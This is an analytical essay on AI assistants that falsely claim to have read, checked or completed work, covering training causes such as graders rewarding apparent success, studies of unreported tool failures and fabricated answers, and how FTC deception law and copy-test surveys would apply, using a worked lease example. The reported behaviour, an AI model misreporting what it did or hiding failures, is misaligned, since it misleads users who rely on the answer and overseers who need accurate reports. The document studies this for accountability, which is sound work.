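The leading explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader sees only the final response, a convincing false claim to have read every file can score as well as a true one. A response that admits to gaps may score worse.

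Smyth and colleagues suggest another way training could lead to overclaiming. The training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did the work they reported. In that case, training would not have separated doing the work from saying it was done, and the difference would appear only later, when a job was tedious enough that the models tended to skip work and still report it as done.

Checking takes more work and costs more when the evidence is hard to find. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put 41 financial questions to six models, first with only the relevant documents and then with the same documents buried among others. With the evidence buried, the models made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls, each correct answer cost 1.6 to 7 times as much, and accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points. Sánchez counted wrong answers, not false reports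 of checking, but the results show how much effort a model could save by claiming to have finished a search it had cut short.

There is some direct evidence that training has this effect. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its actions on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether the same pressure produced the overclaims in OverclaimBench.

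OpenAI tried to fix this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The training seems to have worked only in some situations. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 never concealed the problem when the requested document did not exist, but it gave an answer without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of the tasks with a broken file reader. The later GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews.

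The way a deployer asks for an answer can also make unreported failures more common. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which leaves no obvious place to write "I could not open the file". When they removed that requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems also helped, cutting GLM-4.5's rate from 77.5% to 30%.

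Models sometimes falsely report checking text that they did receive. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, in some runs it approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if it had recognised a familiar argument and filled in what should have been there. Those responses also included the claim that the model had checked the proof line by line. The action log cannot show that such a claim is false, because the model did receive the proof.

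Another proposed cause is lost context, where an agent in a long session may fail to carry forward what it learned or was told earlier. Tang and colleagues attribute 4.3% of all their episodes to lost context, including one where an agent returned to a design that the user had already replaced. They could not determine a cause from the logs for nearly half of the misreporting episodes. Forgetting cannot explain why files went unread in OverclaimBench, because a file counted as touched even if its text later dropped out of the model's input. It might explain why a model lost track of which files it had opened.

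Assistants have also made false reports after a tool failed, particularly when the tool did not report an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts from fictional company records, such as an account balance, and arranged for the tool to return nothing usable. Over 688 questions, 14.1% of the responses were dishonest. All but one of these gave an answer that the tool's output did not support, and the other blamed a restriction that did not exist. No responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and returned the value blacked out.

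But a clear error message does not always prevent a false report. The broken tools in Guo and colleagues' experiment also returned error messages, and most of the models usually answered anyway. The kind of question may explain some of the difference. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question about a file it never opened, but it has little basis for guessing the exact balance of a fictional account.

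## Net impression and implied claims, applied to an assistant's answer

American law can apply to both express and implied verification claims, because the FTC judges a communication by its net impression, the overall message that a reasonable consumer takes from it. The FTC's 1983 Deception Statement explains this approach and sets out the three elements of deception. It is a policy letter, but courts have adopted its test. None of the leading cases involved an AI system, so applying them to an assistant's answer requires an argument by analogy.

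### Finding the claim

The words of an express claim establish what the company claimed. To find an implied claim, the FTC first examines the communication itself, including the whole document, the placing of phrases next to each other, the nature of the claim and the nature of the transaction. One of its examples is the old Listerine label, which put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a reference to colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the two phrases together conveyed that Listerine could cure, prevent or relieve colds, although the label did not state that it cured them.

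A product's name alone can imply a false claim. The FTC's *In the Matter of Thompson Medical Company, Inc* (1984) concerned Aspercreme, a pain-relieving cream that contained no aspirin. The FTC barred the company from using that name for any product without a significant amount of aspirin and ordered it to add a disclaimer to its advertising. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *Thompson Medical Co., Inc. v. F.T.C* (1986).

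If the FTC cannot settle a claim's meaning through its own reading, it turns to outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys and copy tests. In *ECM BioFilms* (2017), a federal appeals court accepted surveys as proof of an implied claim. Sayyed (2026) cites the case in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, a response to an FTC proposal on the accuracy of AI systems. Sayyed directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021.

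### Five ounces of milk

The best-known case on when the FTC can do without a survey involved advertisements for Kraft Singles, a brand of cheese slices. In the early 1980s, Kraft began losing customers to cheaper imitation slices. It responded with advertisements stressing that each Single took five ounces of milk to make. In one television advertisement, a mother considers buying imitation slices for her daughter but decides against it. She explains that imitation slices "use hardly any milk", "But Kraft has five ounces per slice", and "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." On screen, milk fills a glass to a five-ounce mark.

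Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice. But Judge Flaum (1992) explained in *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* that about 30% of the milk's calcium was lost in processing, and that most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as a Single. The FTC found that the advertisement falsely implied both that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and that it had more than an imitation slice. It inferred the milk claim from the word "has", the repetition of the amount, the word "so" joining the milk to the calcium, and the picture of the glass.

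Kraft later changed "has" to "is made from" and added small print disclosing that a slice had 70% of the calcium. The judge who first heard the case thought these changes were too confusing and inconspicuous to correct the impression.

On appeal, Kraft mainly argued that the FTC was wrong to rely on its own reading. It said five commissioners could not know what shoppers would take from an advertisement, so the law should require outside evidence for every implied claim. Flaum, writing for the court, disagreed and held that the FTC may rely on its own analysis if the claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". He placed implied claims on a continuum from obvious to barely discernible, and warned the FTC against "a fishing expedition" at the barely discernible end. He also conceded that there was a compelling policy argument for requiring outside evidence as a rule.

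A second set of advertisements in the campaign showed children posing for a class photograph and made no comparison with imitation slices. The FTC found that these advertisements also made the milk claim, but not the claim to have more calcium than imitations.

Kraft argued that everything in the class-photograph advertisements was true. Flaum replied that "even literally true statements can have misleading implications", because the average consumer is unlikely to know that processing removes calcium. Similarly, users of an assistant often can't see how much of a document reached the model.

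### What silence conveys

The FTC considers an omission misleading if the missing information was needed to keep a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from misleading people. Many omissions are lawful even though the information would have helped consumers. In a later statement on food advertising, the FTC explained that a seller's silence is deceptive only if the circumstances give it a particular, false meaning.

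Two cases cited in the FTC's Deception Statement show the difference. In one, a car dealer sold late-model used cars at close to list price without disclosing how their previous users had treated them. The FTC found this misleading because buyers were likely to assume a car at that price had not been used in a way that might substantially reduce its value. In the other, a company sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska, and the FTC dismissed the complaint because its own lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand.

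An assistant is more like the car dealer when it reviews a program and lists the defects it found but does not mention the files it never opened. The user asked for a review of the whole program, so the omission implies that the assistant read every file. If a user asks a general question about leases and the assistant answers without mentioning that it looked nothing up, the case is more like that of the Alaskan crafts. Some users may assume that it searched, but somebody would have to show that they do.

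### Reasonable readers, opinions and puffery

A company is not liable for every misunderstanding, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, which is the FTC's stock example. But an interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and if a message has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. The usual standard is that "at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers" would interpret the message that way. Judge Srinivasan (2015) applied this standard in *POM Wonderful, LLC, et al., Petitioners v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* to a pomegranate juice company whose advertisements had claimed benefits against heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction.

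The FTC judges a message aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would take it. Its example is drug advertisements addressed to doctors. Programmers who buy a coding agent may know that such tools skip files, but a chat app for the general public has users who have never heard of a tool call.

Phrasing a claim as an opinion offers only limited protection. The FTC generally does not challenge honest opinions if consumers understand their source and limits, but it can act on an opinion that misrepresents its basis. "I think your lease is fine" is an opinion, but if it implies that the assistant based it on reading the lease, that implied claim would be open to challenge if the assistant had not read it.

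Puffery is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. Sayyed puts slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" in this category. That seems right, since no record could prove them false, whereas an action log can disprove "I reviewed the full lease". Adding puffery to a factual claim does not help the company much. When a seller called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the puffery defence because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable. "Meticulous" might do the same in "a meticulous review of all 40 pages".

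### Neither intent nor loss

The test is whether a practice is likely to mislead, so the FTC does not have to find anyone who was misled. HBW Insight, a trade publication, reported a case about advertising that falsely implied Doan's pills relieved back pain better than other painkillers. The appeals court wrote, "There is no requirement of actual deceit."

The FTC also does not have to prove intent. Under *POM Wonderful*, liability is strict when the FTC seeks only an injunction, even for people who spread false advertising unwittingly. Sayyed, who criticizes much of the FTC's proposal on AI, agrees that motive is irrelevant. A company therefore could not defend an assistant's false claim, "I reviewed the full lease," by showing that the model had no intent to deceive or that no employee had seen the sentence. Intent may still matter when the FTC seeks restitution or penalties, because the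 strict rule in *POM Wonderful* does not extend to them.

If a company intended to make an implied claim, the FTC presumes that interpreting the claim that way is reasonable and infers that it mattered to consumers. Kraft's internal documents showed that it had designed its advertisements to present Singles as better than imitations. A similar document is unlikely to exist for a single sentence from an assistant, so the FTC usually couldn't rely on either the presumption or the inference for implied verification claims.

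### "I checked" and "tests show"

An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC reasons in its policy statement on substantiation that such a claim implies the company has grounds for it, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none. In effect, the FTC holds companies to Grice's rule against saying things without adequate evidence.

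How much evidence the company needs depends on what the claim conveys about the evidence. If it conveys nothing, the FTC weighs six factors from a 1972 case against Pfizer:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of obtaining evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation* (2011) describes deciding how much support a claim needs as essentially a cost/benefit analysis. But if an advertisement says "tests prove", "doctors recommend" or "studies show", the FTC expects the company to have at least the level of support it advertised.

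Such claims are establishment claims. Srinivasan explains that a company that names a specific kind of proof must have it. In an example from *Dietary Supplements*, an FTC guide for advertisers, a company that writes "university studies prove" needs university studies. A vaguer claim, such as "medically proven", requires enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

"I reviewed the full lease; there is no fee" has the same structure as "university studies prove that this supplement works". Both state a conclusion and its basis, and the statement about the basis can be false even when the conclusion is true. If the log shows that the assistant opened only 12 pages of a longer lease, the company lacks the support claimed in the answer. A green tick or the bare word "verified" is more like "medically proven" because it doesn't specify what was checked or how. The sensible standard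 is then what people competent at the task would accept as verification. For a report that software works, that would presumably include running the software.

The Supreme Court dealt with a false claim of proof in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (1965). Television advertisements for a shaving cream called Rapid Shave appeared to show a razor clearing sandpaper moments after someone applied the cream. Real sandpaper of that kind needed to soak for about 80 minutes, and the "sandpaper" on screen was plexiglass with sand stuck to it. Leaving aside the soaking time, Chief Justice Warren assumed that the cream could shave sandpaper and that the company had run an experiment to confirm it. The advertisements still falsely implied that viewers were seeing the test for themselves.

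Colgate argued that buyers care whether a product works, not how an advertisement shows it. The Court held that the false demonstration was still deceptive. Sellers might consider the public's "desire for verification of a product claim" an irrational habit, but they could not use a misrepresentation to overcome it. Warren compared the demonstration to a false testimonial and to a false statement that someone had "certified" a claim, both of which are deceptive even if the product is as good as the seller says.

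The comparison with assistants is imperfect because Colgate offered viewers proof beyond its own word, while "I reviewed the full lease" only gives the tenant more of the company's word. But an advertiser that says "tests show" also offers only its own word, and the FTC still requires it to have the tests. The assistant's claim is worse in another respect, because the Court assumed that Colgate had really done its experiment, whereas the assistant never opened 28 of the pages.

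These rules allow an assistant to describe partial work honestly. The FTC does not treat every mention of a study as an establishment claim, and Srinivasan contrasted the juice advertisements with ones that describe research in enough detail for consumers to judge it. The company had called its studies "promising", "initial" and "preliminary", but the FTC thought these words put a positive spin on the results without giving any real warning. By the same reasoning, "on an initial review, there is no fee" would do little to correct the impression that the assistant had read the lease, whereas from "I read pages 1 to 12" the user would know exactly what the answer was based on.

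### The answer is not an advertisement

Nearly all of this law developed around advertising. The FTC's substantiation policy covers objective claims about "the item or service advertised", but an assistant's statement that "there is no fee" is a claim about a lease. If the policy covered such statements, an AI company would need evidence in advance for every factual sentence its product wrote, on any subject. That would turn a rule about selling into a general duty to be right, which is a good reason not to apply the policy to everything an assistant says. Verification claims fit the policy more easily, because "I reviewed the full lease" describes the service the company has just supplied.

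The Deception Statement also applies outside advertising. It refers to promised services, and the FTC considers the entire "transaction or course of dealing", which can include a salesperson's spoken statements. The FTC also cites its complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting oil filters, information that matters mainly to people who already have the car. The complaint shows how the FTC interprets its powers, but it is not a court ruling.

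The FTC has also treated a service's own output as capable of deceiving its users. In its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015), the FTC reasoned that people expect a search engine to rank results by relevance. Undisclosed paid results are therefore deceptive, because knowing about the payment would probably influence decisions about the search engine and its results. But the hidden fact in that example was advertising, and the FTC expressly limited the statement to commercial speech. A company could argue that an answer about a lease is not commercial speech and has stronger First Amendment protection. Sayyed notes that the Supreme Court has not decided the constitutional status of the choices that shape a model's output. However, a statement about whether a paid service did its work is more like a line on a repair bill than an opinion on politics,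 and the two need not get the same protection.

The test is also harder to apply to an assistant's answers because each answer goes to one person, while an advertisement reaches millions of people in the same words. When the audience is one tenant, it is hard to say what a "significant minority" would understand. The FTC has applied its test to sales pitches, which also vary from one customer to the next, so this difficulty does not rule out applying it to answers. In practice, the FTC would probably need to show a pattern, such as an assistant regularly telling people who upload long documents that it has read all of them, and then ask how users understand such answers.

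Sayyed makes a related objection to the FTC's July 2026 proposal, which treated marketing lines from several AI companies as an implied promise by the whole industry that its systems aim for the best possible output. He argues that a representation "must be found, not assumed", separately for each company. The same criticism would apply to a theory that every AI answer implies that the answer was checked. But Sayyed would let the FTC act on objectively verifiable matters, such as whether a system "consulted identified sources". A claim to have consulted sources is a verification claim, so even his narrower version of the law would cover it.

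Sayyed also points out that the FTC looks closely before acting against a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because its sellers depend on repeat custom and have little reason to lie. Many AI services are cheap and used daily, but they are not easy to evaluate for false claims of verification, since a user who wants to know what is on the pages the assistant didn't read has to read them. Sayyed accepts that some outputs are harder to assess than others.

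### Would it matter to the customer?

The remaining element is materiality. The FTC presumes it for express claims, for implied claims that the company intended, and for claims that significantly involve health, safety or other matters that would concern a reasonable consumer. Depending on the facts, it also presumes that information about a product's central characteristics is material. Companies can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. Some implied claims carry no presumption, and the FTC promises to take "special caution" to make sure they are material.

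The presumption about express claims fits assistants awkwardly. It relies on a remark by the Supreme Court that a business willing to promote something probably believes customers are interested in it. But nobody at the company chose to promote the sentence "I reviewed the full lease". The rule as written still covers that sentence, but the company would have a reasonable argument for rebutting the presumption.

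The stronger ground is that the claim concerns a central characteristic of the service. A user who uploads a document for review is asking the assistant to read it, so an assistant that has not read it has not supplied what they asked for.

The FTC also presumes materiality where the seller knew or should have known that a claim was false. Developers know that their models sometimes overclaim, but that doesn't tell them that a particular answer is false. The deployer may be more exposed because its software can have the action log when the answer appears. A program could compare "the full lease" in the answer with "pages 1 to 12" in the log before the tenant sees the answer. It is at least arguable that the deployer therefore "should have known" the claim was false.

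Without a presumption, the FTC needs evidence that a claim is material, and *Kraft* gives an idea of how much. In Kraft's own surveys, 71% of respondents rated calcium extremely or very important in their decision to buy Singles. Kraft pointed to another survey, in which only 1.7% said they would stop buying if they knew how processing affected the calcium. Flaum still upheld the FTC's finding. It was reasonable to infer that people who care about calcium would care about a claim that overstated it, and Kraft had kept running the advertisements despite repeated warnings, which suggested that it believed the claim increased sales. An AI company could likewise commission a survey showing that few subscribers would cancel over one unread document, but under *Kraft* that would not be enough to make an assistant's false claim to have read the document immaterial.

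Courts and the FTC differ on which decision the claim has to affect. Some courts, including the one in *POM Wonderful*, refer to the decision to purchase, which the tenant made before she asked about her lease. The FTC uses broader wording, under which material information may affect conduct other than buying. A false report that the assistant had read the lease could lead the tenant to rely on the answer when she would otherwise have asked it to read the rest, which is a decision about how to use the service. The false report could also affect whether she keeps paying, which satisfies the narrower wording too, at least for a subscription that renews each month. Her decision to move out is the one that costs her money, but it is the least certain to count because it is a decision about the lease.

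### The three answers about the lease

In each case, suppose that the company is legally responsible for what the assistant wrote.

**Answer A** ("I reviewed the full lease; there is no fee") is a deceptive representation. It contains an express verification claim, which is false on any ordinary meaning of "reviewed" because 28 pages never reached the model. The tenant acts reasonably in believing a service's plain statement about its own work. The FTC also asks whether consumers could have found the missing information elsewhere. The tenant has the lease, but she could not have learned from it which pages the assistant had opened. The claim is presumptively material because it is express, and it concerns what she asked for.

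If the lease has no fee, Answer A is still deceptive, for the reasons given in the Rapid Shave case. The company could not fix this by reading the other pages afterwards, because the FTC does not let later evidence excuse the lack of a basis at the time, and the claim that the assistant had already reviewed the full lease would still be false. The FTC might well not pursue such a case, since it considers a complaint "often inappropriate" when an unsubstantiated claim turns out to be true. It would have more reason to act if the company's assistant gave answers like this to thousands of people, some of whom did owe a fee.

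**Answer B** ("Your lease has no early-termination fee (see clause 14)") is a closer case. It is wrong about the fee, but if that alone made it deceptive, every important mistake by an assistant would be deceptive too. The better claim to challenge is the implied one, that the assistant had read enough of the lease to know. As in *Kraft*, several features support finding that implied claim: the tenant uploaded the document, she asked about all of it, the answer is an unqualified "no", and the citation makes the answer look like the result of reading. The answer also omits the one fact that would correct this impression, that the assistant stopped at page 12.

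The FTC could reasonably find this claim on the face of the exchange. The company would reply that the citation implies only that the assistant read clause 14, which may be on one of the pages it opened. That reading is possible, but the company is liable if a significant minority of reasonable users take the broader one. Because the claim is implied and unintended, the FTC would be wise to support its reading with a copy test and gather some evidence of materiality. With that evidence, Answer B is probably deceptive.

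The reasonable-basis rule leads to the same result, if it applies to answers at all. Under the Pfizer factors, the assistant would need to read the whole lease to have a reasonable basis for saying it contains no fee. A wrong answer could cost the tenant a substantial fee, a right one would help her decide whether to move, and opening another 28 pages costs the company very little. A lawyer would not tell a client that a lease contained no fee after reading less than a third of it.

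If there is no fee, Answer B may be literally true, like Kraft's class-photograph advertisements. Its implied claim about reading is still false, and in principle the law still covers it. But it is the weakest of the false claims to bring a case on, because the FTC would have to prove what users inferred and why it mattered to them even though the answer was correct.

**Answer C** ("I read pages 1 to 12 and found no fee there") is not deceptive, even if there is a fee on page 31. Both of its statements match the log, and it includes the fact that Answer B leaves out. But the FTC warns that accurate text may not cure a false headline, so a deployer that displayed Answer C under a large "No fees found" might mislead people who read only the headline. Answer C also would not excuse false advertising. If the deployer had advertised that it would read every page of a customer's lease, Answer C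 would be good evidence that it had not kept that promise.

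## What users take an answer to mean, and how that is proved

Answer B in the lease example ("Your lease has no early-termination fee (see clause 14)") is deceptive only if enough reasonable users would take it to mean that the assistant had read the lease. A survey could test this, and the FTC and the courts have relied on such surveys in advertising cases for decades. Most research on AI users instead measures how much they trust answers and how rarely they check them.

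### The reasonable consumer

Under the FTC's standard, it is enough for a significant minority of consumers to read an answer in the false sense. The FTC also accepts that an interpretation can be reasonable even if particularly sophisticated consumers don't share it, so a company could not defend Answer B by pointing out that software engineers know assistants skip pages. The false reading doesn't have to be the main message either.

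The FTC judges claims aimed at doctors by how doctors would understand them. It does the same for other groups, such as children, the elderly and the terminally ill, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. If a company sold older people an assistant for explaining hospital bills, the FTC would consider how older people understood its answers.

The FTC also considers how familiar the public is with a product. A user can know that an assistant might misread a lease without suspecting that it never opened most of the pages, so an AI company may not be able to rely on the argument that everyone now knows assistants make mistakes.

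The European Directive instead uses the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Its recitals state that this is not a statistical test, so national courts and authorities judge for themselves how the typical consumer would react. A survey showing that 15% of users were misled could therefore decide an American case and carry much less weight in a European one. The Directive makes an exception for groups that are particularly vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could have foreseen the effect on them.

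### How often users check

The most quoted figure is that about nine in ten users do not fact-check AI. According to Sayyed, the FTC used a version of it in its July 2026 proposal, citing a Forbes article. The figure comes from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which covered 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. An AI classifier checked each conversation for 11 behaviours, including fact-checking.

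Anthropic counted conversations, not users, so someone who checked facts in one conversation out of ten would add nine unchecked conversations to the headline figure. It also counted only checking visible in the chat, so it would have missed a user who compared the answer with the lease on her desk. The sample excluded brief exchanges, and Anthropic thinks it leaned towards early adopters.

In the study, the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude had produced a document, a program or something similar, from a base of about 9%. Anthropic suggests that people may not question work that looks finished, but also that they may test it elsewhere.

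Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity from 2023 to 2025. They paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs. In about three-quarters of these, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. An AI model sorted those replies by whether the user accepted the answer, checked it ("What is your source?") or challenged it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of those replies.

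This figure is much higher than Anthropic's, partly because it includes every correction and objection. The rate also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the time.

The same study introduces the term "verification signifier" for wording that suggests outside evidence without letting the reader see it, such as "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." Software found wording that invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a written-out web address in only 1.33%. A small manual check suggested that only about two-thirds of the answers flagged for invoking an authority actually did so, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. Some links that users could see may also have been lost when the conversations were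 exported.

A verification signifier is not always a verification claim. "According to the official notice" implies that the assistant consulted the notice, but "experts recommend eight hours' sleep" may imply only that experts give that advice. The software also did not search for sentences such as "I read your file". The study therefore shows that assistants often sound as if they have evidence, but it does not measure how often they imply that they have just looked at it.

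### What makes people trust an answer

Two experiments found that citations increase people's trust in AI search answers, even when the links are broken or invented. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people representative of US adults search answers on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Valid links raised trust no more than broken or invented ones. The effect of citations was larger among people with less education.

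In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Answers with citations scored higher than answers without them, and one citation raised scores as much as five. Random citations raised scores less than relevant ones, but answers with them still scored higher than answers with none.

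The relevant citations in this experiment were misleading about how the answers were produced. ChatGPT wrote each answer without reading the cited pages, which the researchers' software found afterwards by searching Google for matches. Anyone who took the citations to be the answer's sources was therefore mistaken. People trusted the answers with relevant citations most.

Participants inspected a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or just under 10%. Even hovering over the citation number to see the web address counted as inspecting. Participants who inspected citations gave lower ratings, though they may have looked because they were already suspicious.

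Outside the laboratory, Biswas and Lin found that users were more likely to question answers that invoked an authority. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the laboratory result. Assistants may invoke authorities mostly on subjects where people are inclined to argue, and a phrase such as "research shows" may reassure people less than a numbered link.

Signs of confidence have had less predictable effects. Li and Aral coloured parts of some answers green where the system was confident and orange where it was not. The highlighting reduced trust whether the confidence shown was high or low, although designers expect green to increase it. Showing the model's reasoning had no consistent effect in Biswas and Lin's two collections of conversation records. When an answer included reasoning text, users in one collection leaned towards challenging the answer over asking for evidence, while users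 in the other leaned towards asking for evidence.

Experience with AI does not seem to make people warier. In Li and Aral's experiment, frequent AI users and people who had worked in technology both trusted AI search results more than other people did. This makes it harder for a company to argue that regular users know not to take an answer at face value.

### Trust and the belief that the assistant looked

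All of these findings are about reliance, meaning whether people trust an answer and act on it without checking. An implied verification claim requires people to believe that the assistant read or tested something. The tenant might rely on Answer B because she thinks the assistant read her lease, but also because she has heard that such fees are rare or because she is in a hurry. Sayyed objects to the FTC's use of the nine-in-ten figure on similar grounds. He accepts that the figure may establish reliance, but not that it establishes what consumers expect of the system.

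A user can also hold the belief without relying on the answer. A tenant might be sure that the assistant had read all 40 pages and still ask a lawyer because she doubts its judgment. A study of trust would count her as sceptical, even though she believed the false claim that Answer B implied.

None of these four studies measured whether people thought the assistant had looked anything up. Two of them used recorded conversations, so nobody could question the users. The closest item in Li and Aral's questionnaire was whether the response was "complete", but a response can seem complete to someone who has no opinion about how the system produced it. The chat logs described earlier, in which people pasted web addresses into an assistant that could not browse, are more relevant. Those users evidently thought it could open a page, though the logs don't show what they believed after reading its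 answer.

Research on trust can help prove materiality, but not what users infer from a citation. If a citation makes people trust an answer more, whatever they infer from the citation probably matters to them.

### How a copy test works

A copy test is a survey in which researchers show an advertisement to people from its intended audience and then ask what they took it to mean. According to the FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002), copy tests are the most persuasive kind of outside evidence about meaning, although in most cases the FTC needs only the advertisement. Express claims need no survey, so Answer A ("I reviewed the full lease; there is no fee") would not need one. In 2002, a test for a common consumer product cost between $20,000 and $50,000, not counting survey design.

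The test that the FTC considered in 2005 in a case against Telebrands is a good model. Telebrands sold an electronic belt called Ab Force. Its commercials reminded viewers of "those fantastic electronic ab belt infomercials" and showed people with flat, muscular stomachs, but never said what the belt was for. The FTC's expert had interviewers recruit likely buyers in shopping malls and assign them at random to two groups. The test group saw the real commercial, and the control group saw a version from which he had removed the references to other belts and some of the pictures.

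The control group's commercial works like a placebo in a drug trial. Some people will say an advertisement made a claim because they already believed it, weren't paying attention or tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Subtracting the control group's percentage from the test group's removes most of these answers and leaves the "net takeaway". In the test group, 65.4% said their commercial claimed that Ab Force produced well-defined stomach muscles, compared with 48.1% in the control group, a net takeaway of 17.3%.

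Three other claims had net takeaways between 10.5% and 15.7%, and the FTC held that all four figures were high enough. A fifth claim, that the belt removed fat deposits, had a net takeaway of 3.9%, which could have been due to chance. The FTC cited several court decisions in support. In 1973 an appeals court remarked that it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public. In two later disputes between businesses, courts accepted net figures of 10% and 9%. No law sets a minimum, but a result of 10% or more from a sound survey has usually been enough.

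### A survey about the lease

Suppose researchers recruit 500 adults who have uploaded a document to a chat app in the past year, leaving out anyone who works in AI or market research. Everyone sees the same screen, with a 40-page lease attached and the tenant's question about leaving early. Half, chosen at random, then see Answer B, and the other half see Answer C ("I read pages 1 to 12 and found no fee there"). The main question is how much of the lease the answer says or implies the assistant read. The options are all of it, part of it, none of it, "the answer doesn't say" and "don't know".

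The results below are invented.

| Group | Answer shown | Chose "all of it" |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Answer B | 105 of 250 (42%) |
| Control | Answer C | 35 of 250 (14%) |
| Net takeaway | | 28 percentage points |

Answer C plainly refers to 12 pages, so the 35 people in the control group who chose "all of it" were guessing, reading carelessly, or relying on what they already believed. Some people in the test group presumably did the same, and subtracting the control group's figure allows for them. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 7.5 points, so the true net figure is probably between 20% and 36%. Even 20% is higher than any net figure in the Ab Force case.

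A much weaker result would also be enough. If 14% of the control group chose "all of it", the FTC would need only about 24% of the test group to choose it for a net takeaway of 10%. Answer B could therefore be deceptive even if most users understood it correctly.

### Leading questions

The company's lawyers would first challenge the survey's questions. Asking "Did the assistant read the whole lease before telling you there was no fee?" gives people the idea that it did. A sound survey starts with an open question, such as "What did the answer tell you?", then moves to narrower ones. *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation* (Andrews and Maronick, 1995) describes a case about whether advertisements for Lean Cuisine frozen meals implied that they were low in salt. The judge gave less weight to Stouffer's survey partly because it did not move from open questions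 to closed ones.

Open questions would probably produce low figures for Answer B. Most people would reply that the lease has no fee, because that is what the tenant wanted to know, and few would mention that the assistant had read the lease. The FTC allows for low figures on open questions because people tend to give the main message and stop. An expert for Stouffer testified that researchers often have to treat 8% to 10% as meaningful on such questions.

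The survey should also include a control question about something the assistant could plausibly have done but that Answer B doesn't suggest, such as comparing the lease with local housing law. If 6% of the test group say that the answer implied this, about 6% are probably agreeing with anything. The control topic should be one that people don't link with the claim being tested. In the Stouffer case, the FTC accepted a question about sugar as a control for one about salt, but the judge disapproved of using cholesterol as a control in advertisements that mentioned fat, because people associate cholesterol with fat.

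### The choice of control

The choice of control can change the result more than anything else in the survey. In the Ab Force case, 65.4% of respondents took the commercial to make the claim about stomach muscles. Subtracting the control group's rate left 17.3%, while subtracting the 5% who had agreed with a control question left 60.4%. The FTC thought the 17.3% figure understated the effect, because the control commercial still showed some of the models and the product's name.

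Companies can exploit the choice of control. Stouffer's control was its own advertisement with the challenged claim removed, but the rest was still about healthy eating. The judge called it "a control that assured the outcome", since people who saw it were likely to get the low-salt message too. In the Kraft Singles case, the FTC's side used a different Kraft advertisement as the control. Between 0% and 30% of the people who saw it reported the challenged claims, compared with 47% to 74% of those who saw the challenged advertisements.

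Answer C has the opposite fault, because it contradicts the suggestion that the assistant read everything instead of just leaving it out. Many people may assume that an assistant reads whatever they upload, and Answer C, unlike Answer B, corrects that assumption. The company could therefore argue that some of the 28 points reflect what people believed before they saw any answer.

A third group would help separate the two. Suppose another 250 people see "Your lease has no early-termination fee" without the citation, and 34% of them choose "all of it". The citation then adds 8 points, too few to rule out chance in groups of this size. Most of the belief would come from the flat "no" in reply to a question about an uploaded file. Removing the citation would not solve the problem, but stating which pages the assistant had read probably would.

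The law on beliefs that people already hold is unsettled. In the Ab Force case, the FTC saw no need to discount them because the commercials had deliberately evoked them, but it limited that ruling to the facts of the case. It added that an advertiser might not be liable for a misconception that its advertisement doesn't exploit. An AI company that invites people to upload documents and then answers as if it had read them is closer to exploiting an existing belief than to merely knowing about it. A company that offered only general chat would have a better defence.

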